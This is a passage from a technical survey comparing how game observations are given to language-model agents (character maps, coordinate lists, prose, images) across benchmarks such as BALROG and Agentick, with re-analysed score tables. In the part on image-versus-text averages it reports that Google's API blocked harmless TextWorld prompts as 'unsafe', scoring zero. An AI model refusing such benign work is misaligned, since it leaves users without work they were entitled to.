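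*AutoContext* (2025) avoids the problem in Crafter by representing each position as coordinates [x, y], with x increasing to the east and y to the south. It also adds an action that moves the player to a given position. A tree keeps its coordinates as the player walks, so an old observation of it remains useful. The model can pass the coordinates to this action without translating them into steps.

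Crafter scores from different versions of BALROG may not be comparable. The sample text in the 2024 paper shows that its results come from the old format, but later studies could have used either. *Learning When to Plan* (2025), which appeared three months after the proposal, uses Crafter through BALROG and describes the observations as text with "relative positions", which fits both formats. To compare scores, a reader needs to know the settings of both switches as well as the name of the benchmark.

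### Baba Is AI without edges

Paglieri and colleagues wrote their own wrapper for Baba Is AI. It already gave horizontal and vertical distances separately in 2024, and its direction words (left, right, up and down) match the game's actions. The text begins with the rules currently in force, followed by the position of every object and word block relative to the player. In the sample from their paper, the only active rule is "baba is you". Drawn as a map, the listed positions look like this, with word blocks in capitals and the player as `@`:

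```
.     IS    WIN   .     .
.     KEY   @     .     .
.     .     .     .     .
.     .     .     key   .
.     .     .     .     ball
BABA  IS    YOU   .     BALL
```

No object counts as the goal yet. The player can change this by completing the top row to read "key is win", which can be done in four moves. Moving left pushes the word `KEY` one cell to the left, and moving down, left and then up pushes it into the top row. The player then has to reach the key.

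The wrapper works out which word blocks form an active rule, so the model doesn't have to. The loose blocks `IS` and `WIN` appear only in the list of objects. The text-only version omits the boundary of the grid. The map above is the smallest rectangle that contains everything in the sample, but the actual level could extend further in any direction.

The solution above works without that information because it only uses cells within the listed positions. But to move `WIN` down, the player must stand above it and push. If `WIN` is in the top row of the level, there is nowhere to stand, so the block can never move down. The text is the same whether or not there is another row above `WIN`.

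A model can find the edge by walking towards it and checking whether the positions in the next observation change. This takes a few moves, but experimenting with a block can have permanent results, because a word pushed against the edge may be impossible to retrieve.

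## Maps drawn in characters compared with prose

The text for Baba Is AI leaves out the edge of the level. A character map would show it, because a map has a place for every cell, even an empty one. BALROG adds such a map to the prose for NetHack. But a language model receives the map as a single sequence of tokens and has to work out which cells lie above and below each other. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models do this better than they read sentences.

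### How a tokenizer cuts a row

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build such a tokenizer, developers start with single characters, or the bytes that encode them, and find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text. They merge this pair into a new unit and repeat, often until they have tens of thousands of units. Runs of dots or dashes are common in ordinary documents, so many of them get their own token. A mixture such as `.K#` is rare, so it is usually split into several tokens.

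The number of cells in a token therefore depends on which characters happen to be next to each other. Here are three rows of eight cells, with bars showing one plausible way to cut them:

```
........      |........|
..K.....      |..|K|.....|
#..#..#.      |#|..|#|..|#|.|
```

The rows take one, three and six tokens. The model receives an ID for each token, without the characters inside it, so it can count the cells in the first row only if it has learned how many dots that row's token stands for. *TopoBench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles for language models, shows the same unevenness in the grid puzzle Bridges, where GPT-5-mini's tokenizer turns rows of equal length into different numbers of tokens and many tokens contain parts of two neighbouring cells.

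Tokenizers can also merge digits from neighbouring cells. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) gives the example of an 8 and a 6, which some tokenizers combine into the single token `86`. The model represents this token by a different vector from those for 8 and 6. A single cell can also be split into several tokens. Agentick's maps mark a gold key as `Kg`, which may take two tokens, and a rare symbol can take several because the tokenizer encodes it as bytes.

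Merging several characters into one token makes it harder to find vertical neighbours. If every cell and every line break takes exactly one token, cell (x, y) in a map W cells wide is token number y(W + 1) + x, counting from zero, and the cell below it is always W + 1 tokens later. When tokens cover different numbers of characters, the distance to the cell below varies across the map.

In a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees small coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 simple puzzles when the grids were given as text, and attributes the failures to objects that extend over several lines. GPT-4 did better on puzzles that fit on a single line. It also solved 23 of the 50 simple puzzles when a separate program found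 the objects and the prompt described them directly.

Researchers who train their own network can supply the missing position information. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) gives each cell a code for its x and y coordinates and marks the grid's borders with special tokens. People who prompt an existing model cannot change its position codes, but they can print row and column numbers beside the map.

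### Token counts for a small grid

The four-by-three grid from the first section, with an agent, a key, a locked door and two walls, can illustrate the costs. With a space between cells, its map is:

```
. K # .
> . D .
. . # .
```

A coordinate list for the same scene is:

```
agent (0,1) facing east; yellow key (1,0);
locked yellow door (2,1); walls (2,0), (2,2)
```

| Form | Approximate tokens |
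|---|---|
| Map, one token per cell | 14 |
| Coordinate list | 35 to 40 |
| The four template sentences | 55 to 60 |

The exact counts depend on the tokenizer. The map also needs a legend of perhaps 15 to 20 tokens, which the prompt has to include only once. The three forms differ slightly in content, since the map omits the colours and the lock.

Larger grids can reverse this order. A room of 15 × 15 cells containing only an agent and a key takes about 240 tokens as a map but could take about 20 as a list. A full NetHack map of 21 × 79 cells would take about 1,680 tokens at one per cell, or nearly 27,000 for a history of 16 maps. Merging blank cells into shared tokens shortens such maps, because most of the screen is often blank.

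### Encodings with one token per cell

The spacing needed to give each map cell its own token depends on the model's tokenizer. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) used a different layout of the ARC grids for each tokenizer. The tokenizer of the first LLaMA models creates a separate token for every digit, so the digits could stand side by side. GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for each digit with a space in front, so the prompt needed a space before each cell. For the tokenizer of OpenAI's chat models at the time, the paper found no way to force one token per cell, so it let the digits merge.

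Another solution is to put separators between characters. *Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (2025) writes sequences of letters as lists such as `["a", "b", "b", "a"]`, in which quotation marks and commas keep the letters in separate tokens. It reports that models often count letters at close to chance level when the tokenizer merges them. *TopoBench* does something similar with grids, replacing the symbols with integers separated by commas. This lines up the tokens with the cells but uses more tokens. The effect varied between models in both size and direction.

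Merging several map characters into one token can help a model. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) asked models which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. In the basic version, each dot formed a token with the space after it. Removing the spaces significantly improved accuracy. The paper attributes this to long runs of dots becoming single tokens, which left less to count and made the X stand out. However, this task needs only a rough position. In a maze, a player also has to know whether an opening in one row lies directly below an opening in the row above, and merged tokens make that harder.

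### Agentick's comparison of maps and prose

Agentick, which Berseth released in May 2026, compares maps with prose across 37 tasks. The tasks cover navigation, planning, reasoning, memory, generalization and play with other agents, and include mazes, sliding-tile puzzles and herding sheep into a pen. A generator builds the levels at four difficulties. Berseth fixes the seeds (the numbers that start the random generator) so that every agent plays the same 25 levels for each task and difficulty, or 3,700 games in total.

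All five of Agentick's renderings come from the same state, so an experimenter can change the observation and leave the level, rules and actions as they were. The score compares the agent's return, which is its total reward in a game, with two other players:

score = (agent's return − random player's return) / (reference player's return − random player's return)

Random play scores 0 and the reference player scores 1. For each task, the reference player is a separate program that can look up exact positions and compute shortest paths. If a random player earns 0.1 on average and the reference 0.9, an agent that earns 0.3 scores 0.25. An agent can score above 1, because the reference programs do not always play perfectly.

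Berseth tested language models with two kinds of prompt, both containing only the current observation. One asked for an action's number straight away, and the other asked for two to four sentences of reasoning first.

| Agent | Observation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 250,000 examples | map | 0.447 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120,000 examples | map | 0.354 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | map | 0.309 |
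| Reinforcement learning from scratch | picture | 0.287 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | map | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | prose | 0.181 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | map | 0.023 |

With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B scored about a quarter higher on maps than on prose. Berseth reports that maps also did better for the other Qwen models, but none of them had more than four billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 played only from maps, so Agentick provides no evidence about whether larger models also do better with maps.

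The difference is also small compared with the uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for the map score of 0.228 runs from 0.16 to 0.29, which includes the prose score. Since both formats used the same levels, a level-by-level comparison could be more precise than this interval suggests. The agreement between several models also makes chance a less likely explanation, although models from one family may share the same weaknesses.

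A bigger problem is that the prose can contain less information than the map. In Berseth's sample, the sentences list the keys, doors and goal but no interior walls. If the maze tasks use the same pattern, the prose doesn't show where the corridors are. The model can't learn this from failed moves either, because the prompt has no history. The sample also describes a key as "ahead", apparently relative to the way the agent faces, while the actions are up, down, left and right. A model may therefore have to convert directions, which the map does not require. A better test of layout would use sentences that list every wall and give directions in the same terms as the actions.

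Letting the model reason affected its score much more than the format did. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's map score from 0.023 to 0.228, even though Berseth limited replies to 100 tokens. It lets the model use some tokens to work out where things are before choosing a move.

Berseth trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of maps and reference actions, without any written reasoning. After 250,000 examples it scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it, so training removed the need to reason before choosing an action. Berseth did not train a version on prose, so it remains open whether the map's advantage would survive training. Even with maps, all three commercial models had a success rate of zero on the hard levels of five reasoning tasks, including graph colouring and the puzzle Lights Out.

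### Coordinate lists and JSON

Several experiments compare maps with coordinates, which are written either as plain lists or in JSON, a standard text format for records of named fields. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) tested an agent that had to reach a goal on an empty 5 × 5 grid. Martorell gave the same information about positions in six formats: JSON, chess notation, a map of symbols, a map of words, and prose organized by rows or by columns. Six Llama 3 models played 100 games in each format.

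Models did better with both coordinate formats than with the maps or prose, especially medium-sized models. The eight-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66 per cent of games with JSON and 30 per cent with the symbol map, which gave it the best result of the maps and prose. The gap was smaller for the largest models, which succeeded in more than 74 per cent of games with every format. The 90-billion-parameter model reached 98 per cent with JSON.

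The task suits coordinates. If the agent is at (1, 4) and the goal is at (3, 2), two subtractions give the directions, whereas a map reader first has to find both positions. There are no obstacles, so the rest of the map is useless. *Lost in Aggregation* (Jiang, Luo and Meng, June 2026) tested a harder case by giving three chat models complete mazes and asking for the whole route at once. The mazes had no loops, and their corridors formed a pattern 3, 5 or 7 cells wide. The figures below are the percentages of 150 mazes that each model solved in each format.

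| Model | Prose | Coordinate list | Character map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18 | 17 | 2 |
| Mean | 27 | 34 | 15 |

Here prose did better than the map on average, the reverse of Agentick's result. Rendered images did worst on average. The coordinate list won even though it can be longer than the map. The largest maze is 15 × 15 cells including walls, so its map takes about 240 tokens at one per cell, while a list of the coordinates of its 97 open cells takes about 500 to 600.

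The answer format may have favoured the list, because the models had to write their route as coordinates. A model that reads a map has to convert every step into coordinates, so one miscounted row can spoil an otherwise correct route. Agentick asks only for the next move. Asking for the route as a series of moves, such as "up, up, left", would show how much the output format contributed. Jiang and colleagues also caution that the ranking holds for the average of the models and not for each one. For GPT-4o, the results for the list and the map differed by only one maze.

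Coordinates can also have an advantage when models are tested on larger maps than they were trained on. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models to plan routes on maps of up to 6 × 6 cells and then tested them on larger ones. Models that both received coordinates and reasoned in them adapted best, and still had substantial accuracy on 10 × 10 maps. The token distances above may explain this. The cell below comes 7 tokens later in a drawn map 6 cells wide and 11 tokens later in one 10 cells wide, while in a coordinate list moving down adds 1 to y at either size.

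Character maps do particularly badly when the world is not a grid. In *GROKE* (2026), a language model follows written directions through a street network from OpenStreetMap. It reached the destination in 63 per cent of cases with JSON and about as often with prose, but in only 10 per cent with a character grid. On average, it ended 68 metres from the target with JSON and 175 metres with the grid. JSON can state which streets meet at a junction, whereas the model has to work out those connections from the characters in a grid, where most cells may have nothing to do with the route.

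The case for maps is stronger when many cells matter and the model needs to make only a local decision. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026), which simulates people fleeing a threat in a public square, argues that one symbol on a map shows both what an object is and where it is. If the scene rotates, the map rotates with it and the model can read it the same way, whereas with a coordinate list the model must recalculate the relations between objects.

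The results favour coordinates when there are a few objects in open space and when the answer requires exact positions. They do not show that maps are better than a complete coordinate list in any game. The language models did better with Agentick's map than with its prose, but the prose left out walls, and Berseth did not run the models on Agentick's structured records.

### The layout inside the model

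A model's answers do not show whether it has recovered the layout of a map or found a shortcut, so researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes the text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, while it navigated Minigrid levels one move at a time. They wanted to find out whether its moves followed from its own picture of the level.

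The map showed the whole level, with one token per cell, spaces between the cells, and numbered rows and columns. The letters `A` and `G` marked the agent and the goal. Even with one token per cell, the share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97 per cent on 7 × 7 grids to 79 per cent on 15 × 15 grids. Walls also lowered this share, from 100 per cent in empty rooms to 67 per cent in full mazes.

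Performance did not change significantly when Arghal and colleagues reflected the grids, rotated them by ninety degrees or swapped rows with columns. This fits the argument that a map can rotate without becoming harder to read, but it does not show that vertical neighbours are as easy to find as horizontal ones. If the random grids contain about as many vertical passages as horizontal ones, rotation exchanges the two and leaves the average difficulty unchanged. Comparing the error rates for vertical and horizontal moves would show whether one direction is harder.

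The researchers looked for the layout inside the model by training probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from the model's activations. Each probe received the coordinates of a cell and the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer was right for about 76 per cent of cells, and a simpler linear probe for 39 per cent. The activations therefore contained information about the layout, in a form that takes some computation to extract.

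The probe recovered a blurred map. It usually found the agent and the goal, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label and placed many walls wrongly. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true cells, even on the largest grids. After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy across all cells fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe became better at predicting the next move. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning replaces a broad picture of the level with information about what to do next.

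The blurred map helps explain some mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real level would have been right in the level the probe recovered. But this doesn't prove that the model plans with that map. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a level where the agent or goal stood elsewhere, the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. It changed when they replaced the activations in all the layers at once, but doing so at the map's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different map.

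Martorell's probes of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model suggest that the format affects how the model forms this internal picture. Linear probes recovered positions best at around layer 5 for coordinates and prose, and at around layer 10 for maps, so the model may need more processing to extract positions from a map. Probes trained on one format worked much worse on another, especially when the two formats were of different kinds.

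These experiments used fully visible grids, unlike those in NetHack. Arghal and colleagues also tested maps with hidden areas, where GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, revisited dead ends. It had the earlier maps in its conversation history but rarely reasoned about its past moves.

### Camera images as coloured characters

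A character map does not have to come from a game's internal state. Jiang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Art Turns LLMs into VLA Controllers*, published in June 2026, converted pictures of a table into text so that language models without vision could control a robot arm. (VLA stands for vision-language-action, the usual name for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements.)

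Their program reduces a picture of 1920 × 1080 pixels to 96 × 54 characters, so each character covers 20 × 20 pixels. It chooses characters by colour, marks edges with special characters, and turns the background into blank space. The grid has 5,184 characters, yet every training example, including the instruction, fits within 4,096 tokens. Some characters must therefore share tokens, and those in runs of blank background are the most likely to do so.

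The model receives this grid and an instruction such as "Pick the red object and place it at the red target." It outputs a command to move to given coordinates, grip or release, or a message that the task is impossible. Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on the actions of a path-planning program. They then let the model act in the simulator and used the program to supply the correct action for each situation the model reached. They trained vision-language models the same way, on pictures shrunk to 96 × 54 pixels.

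| Models compared | Tasks completed: characters / pictures (%) | Collisions: characters / pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 80.9 / 83.6 | 13.1 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 80.4 / 79.0 | 13.4 / 12.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 1.2 / 7.0 | 74.1 / 45.2 |

These figures cover simulated tasks that had a solution. The two Qwen versions completed similar numbers of tasks, but the model given pictures collided less often in every pair. Edges drawn in characters may be too coarse for judging narrow gaps. Shrinking the pictures also put the vision models at a disadvantage, since these models can normally use much finer detail. Gemma's poor scores show how much results depend on training, as Jiang and colleagues found it unstable with the settings that worked for the other models.

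All the models that read characters had extensive training on that format, so the results provide little evidence of what a model without that training could do with it. The team also demonstrated the system moving objects with a real arm, but did not measure its success rate. In this demonstration, another program did much of the visual processing before the language model received any text. It found the red, green and blue objects by colour, removed noise and corrected the apparent position of the gripper.

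## What adding an image did in BALROG

BALROG tests the same model with and without a picture, whereas the robot-arm study trained some models on characters and others on pictures. In BALROG's language track, the model receives only text. In the vision track, it also receives one picture of the current state. Paglieri and colleagues ran seven models from 2024 in both tracks and concluded that reliable decisions based on vision were "far outside our reach". Their tables support a narrower conclusion, that the picture clearly hurt the performance of three models and made no clear difference to the other four.

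### What changes between the tracks

A single setting, `max_image_history`, switches between the two tracks. According to the *Evaluation* page of BALROG's documentation, a value of 0 sends no images and a value of 1 sends the current one. The text history stays at 16 entries, so a model in the vision track receives an image of the current state but only text about earlier ones.

| Game | Language track | Vision track |
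|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, Crafter, Baba Is AI | sentences | the same sentences and a picture |
| NetHack | prose and a character map | the same prose and a picture of the map |
| TextWorld | the game's own text | not played |

In MiniHack, the picture probably replaces the character map too.

In BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, the vision track keeps all the text and adds an image. A model that ignored the image would play as well as before, so missing information can't explain a lower score. The image must have made the model use the text less effectively.

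A higher score could mean that the picture was easier for the model to use than the text, or that the picture showed things the text omits, such as a second zombie in Crafter or the edge of the level in Baba Is AI.

BALROG's two tracks hardly test play from pixels alone, because both include text. *VS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to such a test by replacing the images in three games with text descriptions. It reports slightly better play from the text than from the images.

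### Average scores over the same five games

BALROG scores every game from 0 to 100 and gives each game equal weight in the average. The published language and vision averages are not directly comparable, because the language average covers six games and the vision average covers only five, leaving out TextWorld, which has no pictures.

Removing TextWorld from the language average corrects this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.64 over six games and scored 42.06 in TextWorld, so its average over the other five is:

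(6 × 32.64 − 42.06) / 5 = (195.84 − 42.06) / 5 = 153.78 / 5 ≈ 30.8

In the table below, the five-game language averages and the changes are arithmetic from the tables that Paglieri and colleagues published.

| Model | Language, six games | Language, five games | Vision, five games | Change over five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.2 | 25.8 | +0.6 |
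| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 17.6 | 14.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.4 | 18.4 | 15.4 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 30.9 | 22.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 30.5 | 21.0 | −9.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 18.9 | 8.4 | −10.4 |

The correction matters most for the Gemini models. Google's API blocked many of the TextWorld prompts as "unsafe", although they contained nothing dangerous, so Paglieri and colleagues recorded a score of zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to gain 4.8 points from images on the published averages, but it gains only 0.6 over the same five games. Gemini 1.5 Flash goes from a tiny gain to a loss.

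Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B all averaged between 30.5 and 30.9 when they played these five games from text. With a picture added, Sonnet scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4o and 14 higher than Llama, so the models' text scores were a poor guide to their scores with the picture.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. Paglieri and colleagues give a standard error for each score, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if they repeated the test with other random levels. If the runs in the two tracks are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the scores' standard errors. For GPT-4o's five-game averages, this is about 2.0 points, so its loss of 8.4 points is about four times the standard error. For each of the two Llama models, the loss is also more than four times the standard error of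 the difference.

Researchers often treat a difference of less than two standard errors as too small to rule out chance. Sonnet's gain is about 1.6 times its standard error, and the changes for the two Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini are no larger relative to their standard errors.

### Results game by game

Each cell in the next table gives a model's score with text alone, then its score with text and an image, both with standard errors. BabyAI and Baba Is AI scores count only wins, while a Crafter score is the percentage of the 22 achievements that the model unlocked.

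| Model | BabyAI | Crafter | Baba Is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 ± 6.6 → 82.0 ± 5.4 | 32.7 ± 3.2 → 37.3 ± 3.1 | 37.5 ± 4.4 → 34.5 ± 4.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.4 ± 4.4 → 58.4 ± 4.4 | 30.2 ± 2.9 → 33.5 ± 2.1 | 32.0 ± 3.3 → 31.4 ± 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50.0 ± 7.1 → 43.2 ± 4.4 | 20.0 ± 0.7 → 20.7 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 2.3 → 8.3 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 ± 4.5 → 38.0 ± 4.3 | 15.9 ± 2.1 → 19.9 ± 3.1 | 15.6 ± 2.5 → 16.4 ± 2.6 |
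| GPT-4o | 77.6 ± 3.7 → 62.0 ± 4.3 | 33.1 ± 2.3 → 26.8 ± 3.7 | 33.7 ± 3.3 → 18.6 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 72.0 ± 6.4 → 66.0 ± 6.7 | 31.7 ± 1.4 → 14.5 ± 1.8 | 43.9 ± 3.5 → 21.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 50.0 ± 7.1 → 18.0 ± 5.4 | 26.2 ± 3.3 → 15.9 ± 1.2 | 15.6 ± 2.5 → 5.8 ± 1.6 |

**BabyAI.** GPT-4o scored highest with text alone and third-highest when images were added. Llama 3.2 11B won half its games with text alone but fewer than one in five with images. Sonnet improved by 14 points with images and took first place. Paglieri and colleagues write that every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse with images, but their own tables show that Sonnet improved.

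They report 25 seeds for each of the five BabyAI tasks, or 125 games per model. The standard errors suggest that some models played fewer. For a game that a model either wins or loses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of wins and n the number of games. Sonnet's text score of 68 per cent, with an error of 6.6 points, gives:

n = 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.066² ≈ 50

GPT-4o's error margins are consistent with 125 games. If Sonnet played 50 games in each track, its wins rose from 34 to 41. Gemini 1.5 Flash seems to have played 50 games with text alone and 125 with images, so its two scores can't come from exactly the same set of games.

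The tables also combine the five tasks into one score, so they don't show whether an image helped models place one object next to another. Paglieri and colleagues noticed that models had trouble with this, and a picture of the layout might help.

**Crafter.** Four of the seven models scored higher with the image, but each gain was smaller than two standard errors. Each model played ten games. Sonnet's gain of 4.5 points is one extra achievement per game, from about seven to about eight. Llama 3.2 90B lost 17 points, or almost four achievements per game, even though it still received the text it had played well with before.

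**Baba Is AI.** Llama 3.2 90B had the best text-only score, but it won half as many games when an image was added. GPT-4o's wins also fell by almost half. Sonnet's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores changed by much less than their standard errors. Paglieri and colleagues used 40 levels with five seeds each, or 200 games, but Sonnet's standard errors are consistent with about 120 games.

**MiniHack.** The scores and errors are consistent with 40 games per model in each track. Sonnet won six games from text and nine with pictures, while GPT-4o went from four wins to two and GPT-4o-mini from four to one. The seven models together won 21 of 280 games from text and 17 of 280 with pictures. No model solved a Boxoban puzzle in either track, with a character map or with a picture.

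**NetHack.** This is the game in which Paglieri and colleagues explicitly replaced the character map with a picture, but all the scores were too close to zero to show which kind of map works better. A model's score is the percentage of recorded human players who went on to win after reaching the same dungeon level or the same experience level, whichever percentage is higher. Over five games per model, the best average with pictures was Sonnet's 1.2 per cent. The best from text was 1.6 per cent, by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model that they did not test with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game, using pictures, and even that ended with the character on dungeon level 3.

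Sonnet's average was 4.7 points higher, and 4.3 of those points came from only ten extra wins, seven in BabyAI and three in MiniHack.

### Crafter in three dimensions

Crafter's picture is a flat grid of small tiles seen from above. Paglieri and colleagues suspected that such pictures were rare in the models' training data, and that models might do better with a more familiar style. The web has many pictures of Minecraft with accompanying text, so they built a version of Crafter that draws the scene in 3D with Minecraft's object models and textures, and had the seven models play it.

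| Model | Flat tiles | 3D Minecraft textures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.3 ± 3.1 | 25.5 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5 ± 2.1 | 30.5 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 26.8 ± 3.7 | 24.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.7 ± 4.4 | 19.1 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 ± 3.1 | 17.3 ± 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 23.6 ± 1.5 | 15.9 ± 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 10.0 ± 1.1 | 12.3 ± 1.4 |

Six models scored lower with the 3D pictures than with the flat ones. Llama 3.2 90B scored 2.3 points higher, which is only a little more than one standard error of the difference. Sonnet had seemed to benefit slightly from the flat pictures, but with the 3D ones it scored almost 12 points lower, below its text-only score.

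The flat-tile scores above for the two Llama models differ from those in the paper's main Crafter table, which gives 15.9 rather than 23.6 for the 11B model and 14.5 rather than 10.0 for the 90B model. The scores for the other five models match. The 11B model's score and standard error in the main table are almost identical to its 3D result (15.91 ± 1.16 and 15.90 ± 1.15), so the main table may contain the 3D result by mistake. There is no similar match for the 90B model.

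If the main table used the values from the 3D comparison, the 11B model's five-game vision average would rise from 8.4 to 10.0 and the 90B model's would fall from 21.0 to 20.1. Both models would still score far lower with images than without. But most of the 11B model's loss in Crafter would disappear.

Paglieri and colleagues take the 3D result as a sign that unfamiliar textures are not the main problem, though they call it preliminary. The test also changed the viewpoint. In a flat picture seen from above, every cell is the same size, and a model can find a tree two cells to the left by counting. In a 3D scene, distant cells look smaller and near objects can hide far ones. The familiar textures may have helped while the new viewpoint hurt performance. Drawing Minecraft textures on the original flat grid would test familiarity alone.

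Later work also treats 3D pictures as harder. *VISTA* (2026) describes a harness designed for visual input and uses it to play the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which are normally displayed as a flat grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Its tests include 3D versions of the games as a more difficult visual condition, and the harness significantly improved play in them. How well a model handles a 3D scene therefore depends partly on its harness, and BALROG's harness did little more than attach the picture to the text.

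### Why a picture might lower a score

One of several explanations Paglieri and colleagues offer is that vision-language models learn mostly from photographs and captions, and that their training rewards describing a picture more than choosing an action. Pictures of game grids look very different from photographs. This could explain why a model gets nothing useful from the picture, but if the model could ignore a useless picture, its score would stay the same.

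Adding a picture can only do harm if it interferes with the model's use of the text. Suppose the text in BabyAI mentions "a blue box 3 steps right", but the model misreads the picture and places the box two steps to the right. If it then uses the position from the picture instead of the correct one from the text, it turns one step too early and misses the box. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the added picture confused GPT-4o and the Llama models in some such way, but they did not test how.

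A control with misleading or blank pictures could help narrow down the cause. If a blank picture lowered a model's score as much as a real one, the presence of an image in the prompt would be the problem, whereas if only real pictures lowered it, the model would more likely be misreading the game. BALROG also records every reply that is not a valid action, so researchers could check whether models with pictures choose worse moves or just fail to use the required wording more often.

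The harness also prompted models for the next action without a written reasoning step. In Agentick's tests, a few sentences of reasoning raised a small model's score with map observations about tenfold. Writing down what they saw and comparing it with the text might also have helped models in BALROG's vision track, but this is a guess.

Paglieri and colleagues also offer the explanation that models received only one picture per turn, with the rest of the history as text, a constraint they chose to reduce computation. A single picture can't show which way a zombie is moving or whether the last push moved a block, so it can only help so much. But the text history was the same in both tracks, so the one-picture limit doesn't explain why a model would do worse with a picture than with text alone. Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also held up well under the same limit, as Paglieri and colleagues point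 out for Sonnet.

Token use may no longer be a strong reason for the limit. In *VISTA*, a 512 × 512-pixel picture takes about 308 tokens, so 16 pictures would take about 4,900, although the number varies with the model and the picture size. BALROG's code already accepts longer picture histories, so testing the explanation would mean changing one number.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Sonnet did better with images because of its training on computer use, in which a model looks at pictures of a screen and decides what to click or type. This is plausible, since both that training and BALROG involve choosing actions from pictures and text. But the explanation rests on one model, whose gain could be chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did no worse with images, which Paglieri and colleagues do not attribute to computer use. A convincing test would compare versions of one model with and without this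 training.

Training on the games themselves can teach a model to use pictures and text together. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that adding captions to the pictures improved learning in all four tasks it tested. The comparison had no text-only condition, so it doesn't show whether the pictures added anything to the captions.

Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that current multimodal transformers, the type of neural network these models use, handle text better than pictures. This may have been true of most models in 2024, but a general weakness of transformers would not by itself explain why GPT-4o lost 8.4 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost none. Differences in training data and in how developers connect the visual and language parts of a model are more likely to matter.

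### Newer models and the leaderboard

All seven models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Paglieri and colleagues update a public leaderboard every Monday. Entrants submit to a BALROG repository with separate folders for language and vision agents, and are asked to include logs of their games. A tick on the leaderboard means the BALROG team had access to the agent and reproduced some of its results.

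Comparing the two leaderboard tracks can show the effect of adding an image only if the same model appears in both with the same harness. Entrants may change the prompting method and the length of the history, so a higher score in one track could come from better prompts. Any language average that includes TextWorld also needs the correction described above. It is therefore unclear whether current models still lose points when BALROG adds an image.

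Models have clearly become better at playing from text. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) uses BALROG's BabyAI tasks to study how agents learn reusable skills. Its baseline agent uses ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. This agent did so well on four of the five tasks that the paper used only the remaining one, in which the agent must pick up one object and then go to another. The 2024 text scores, the best of which was 78 per cent, are well out of date.

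This also makes BabyAI less useful for testing whether images help. If a model wins nearly every game from text, adding an image can barely raise its score but can still lower it. A new comparison would need tasks hard enough that models using only text still have room to improve.

MiniHack might serve for now, although its scores have risen too. The best MiniHack score from text in the 2024 BALROG paper was 15 per cent. *GlyphBench* (2026) ran five models with BALROG's original text and with a format of its own, which shows the game as a grid of characters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65 per cent on MiniHack from BALROG's text and 85 per cent from the grid.

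In Crafter, all five models in *GlyphBench* did better on average with the character grid than with BALROG's sentences. Like Crafter's picture, the grid can show objects and exact positions that the sentences omit. The 2024 models could see those details in the vision track but gained at most about one achievement per game. The newer models seem able to use a complete layout given as text, though the grid differs from the sentences in wording as well as content.

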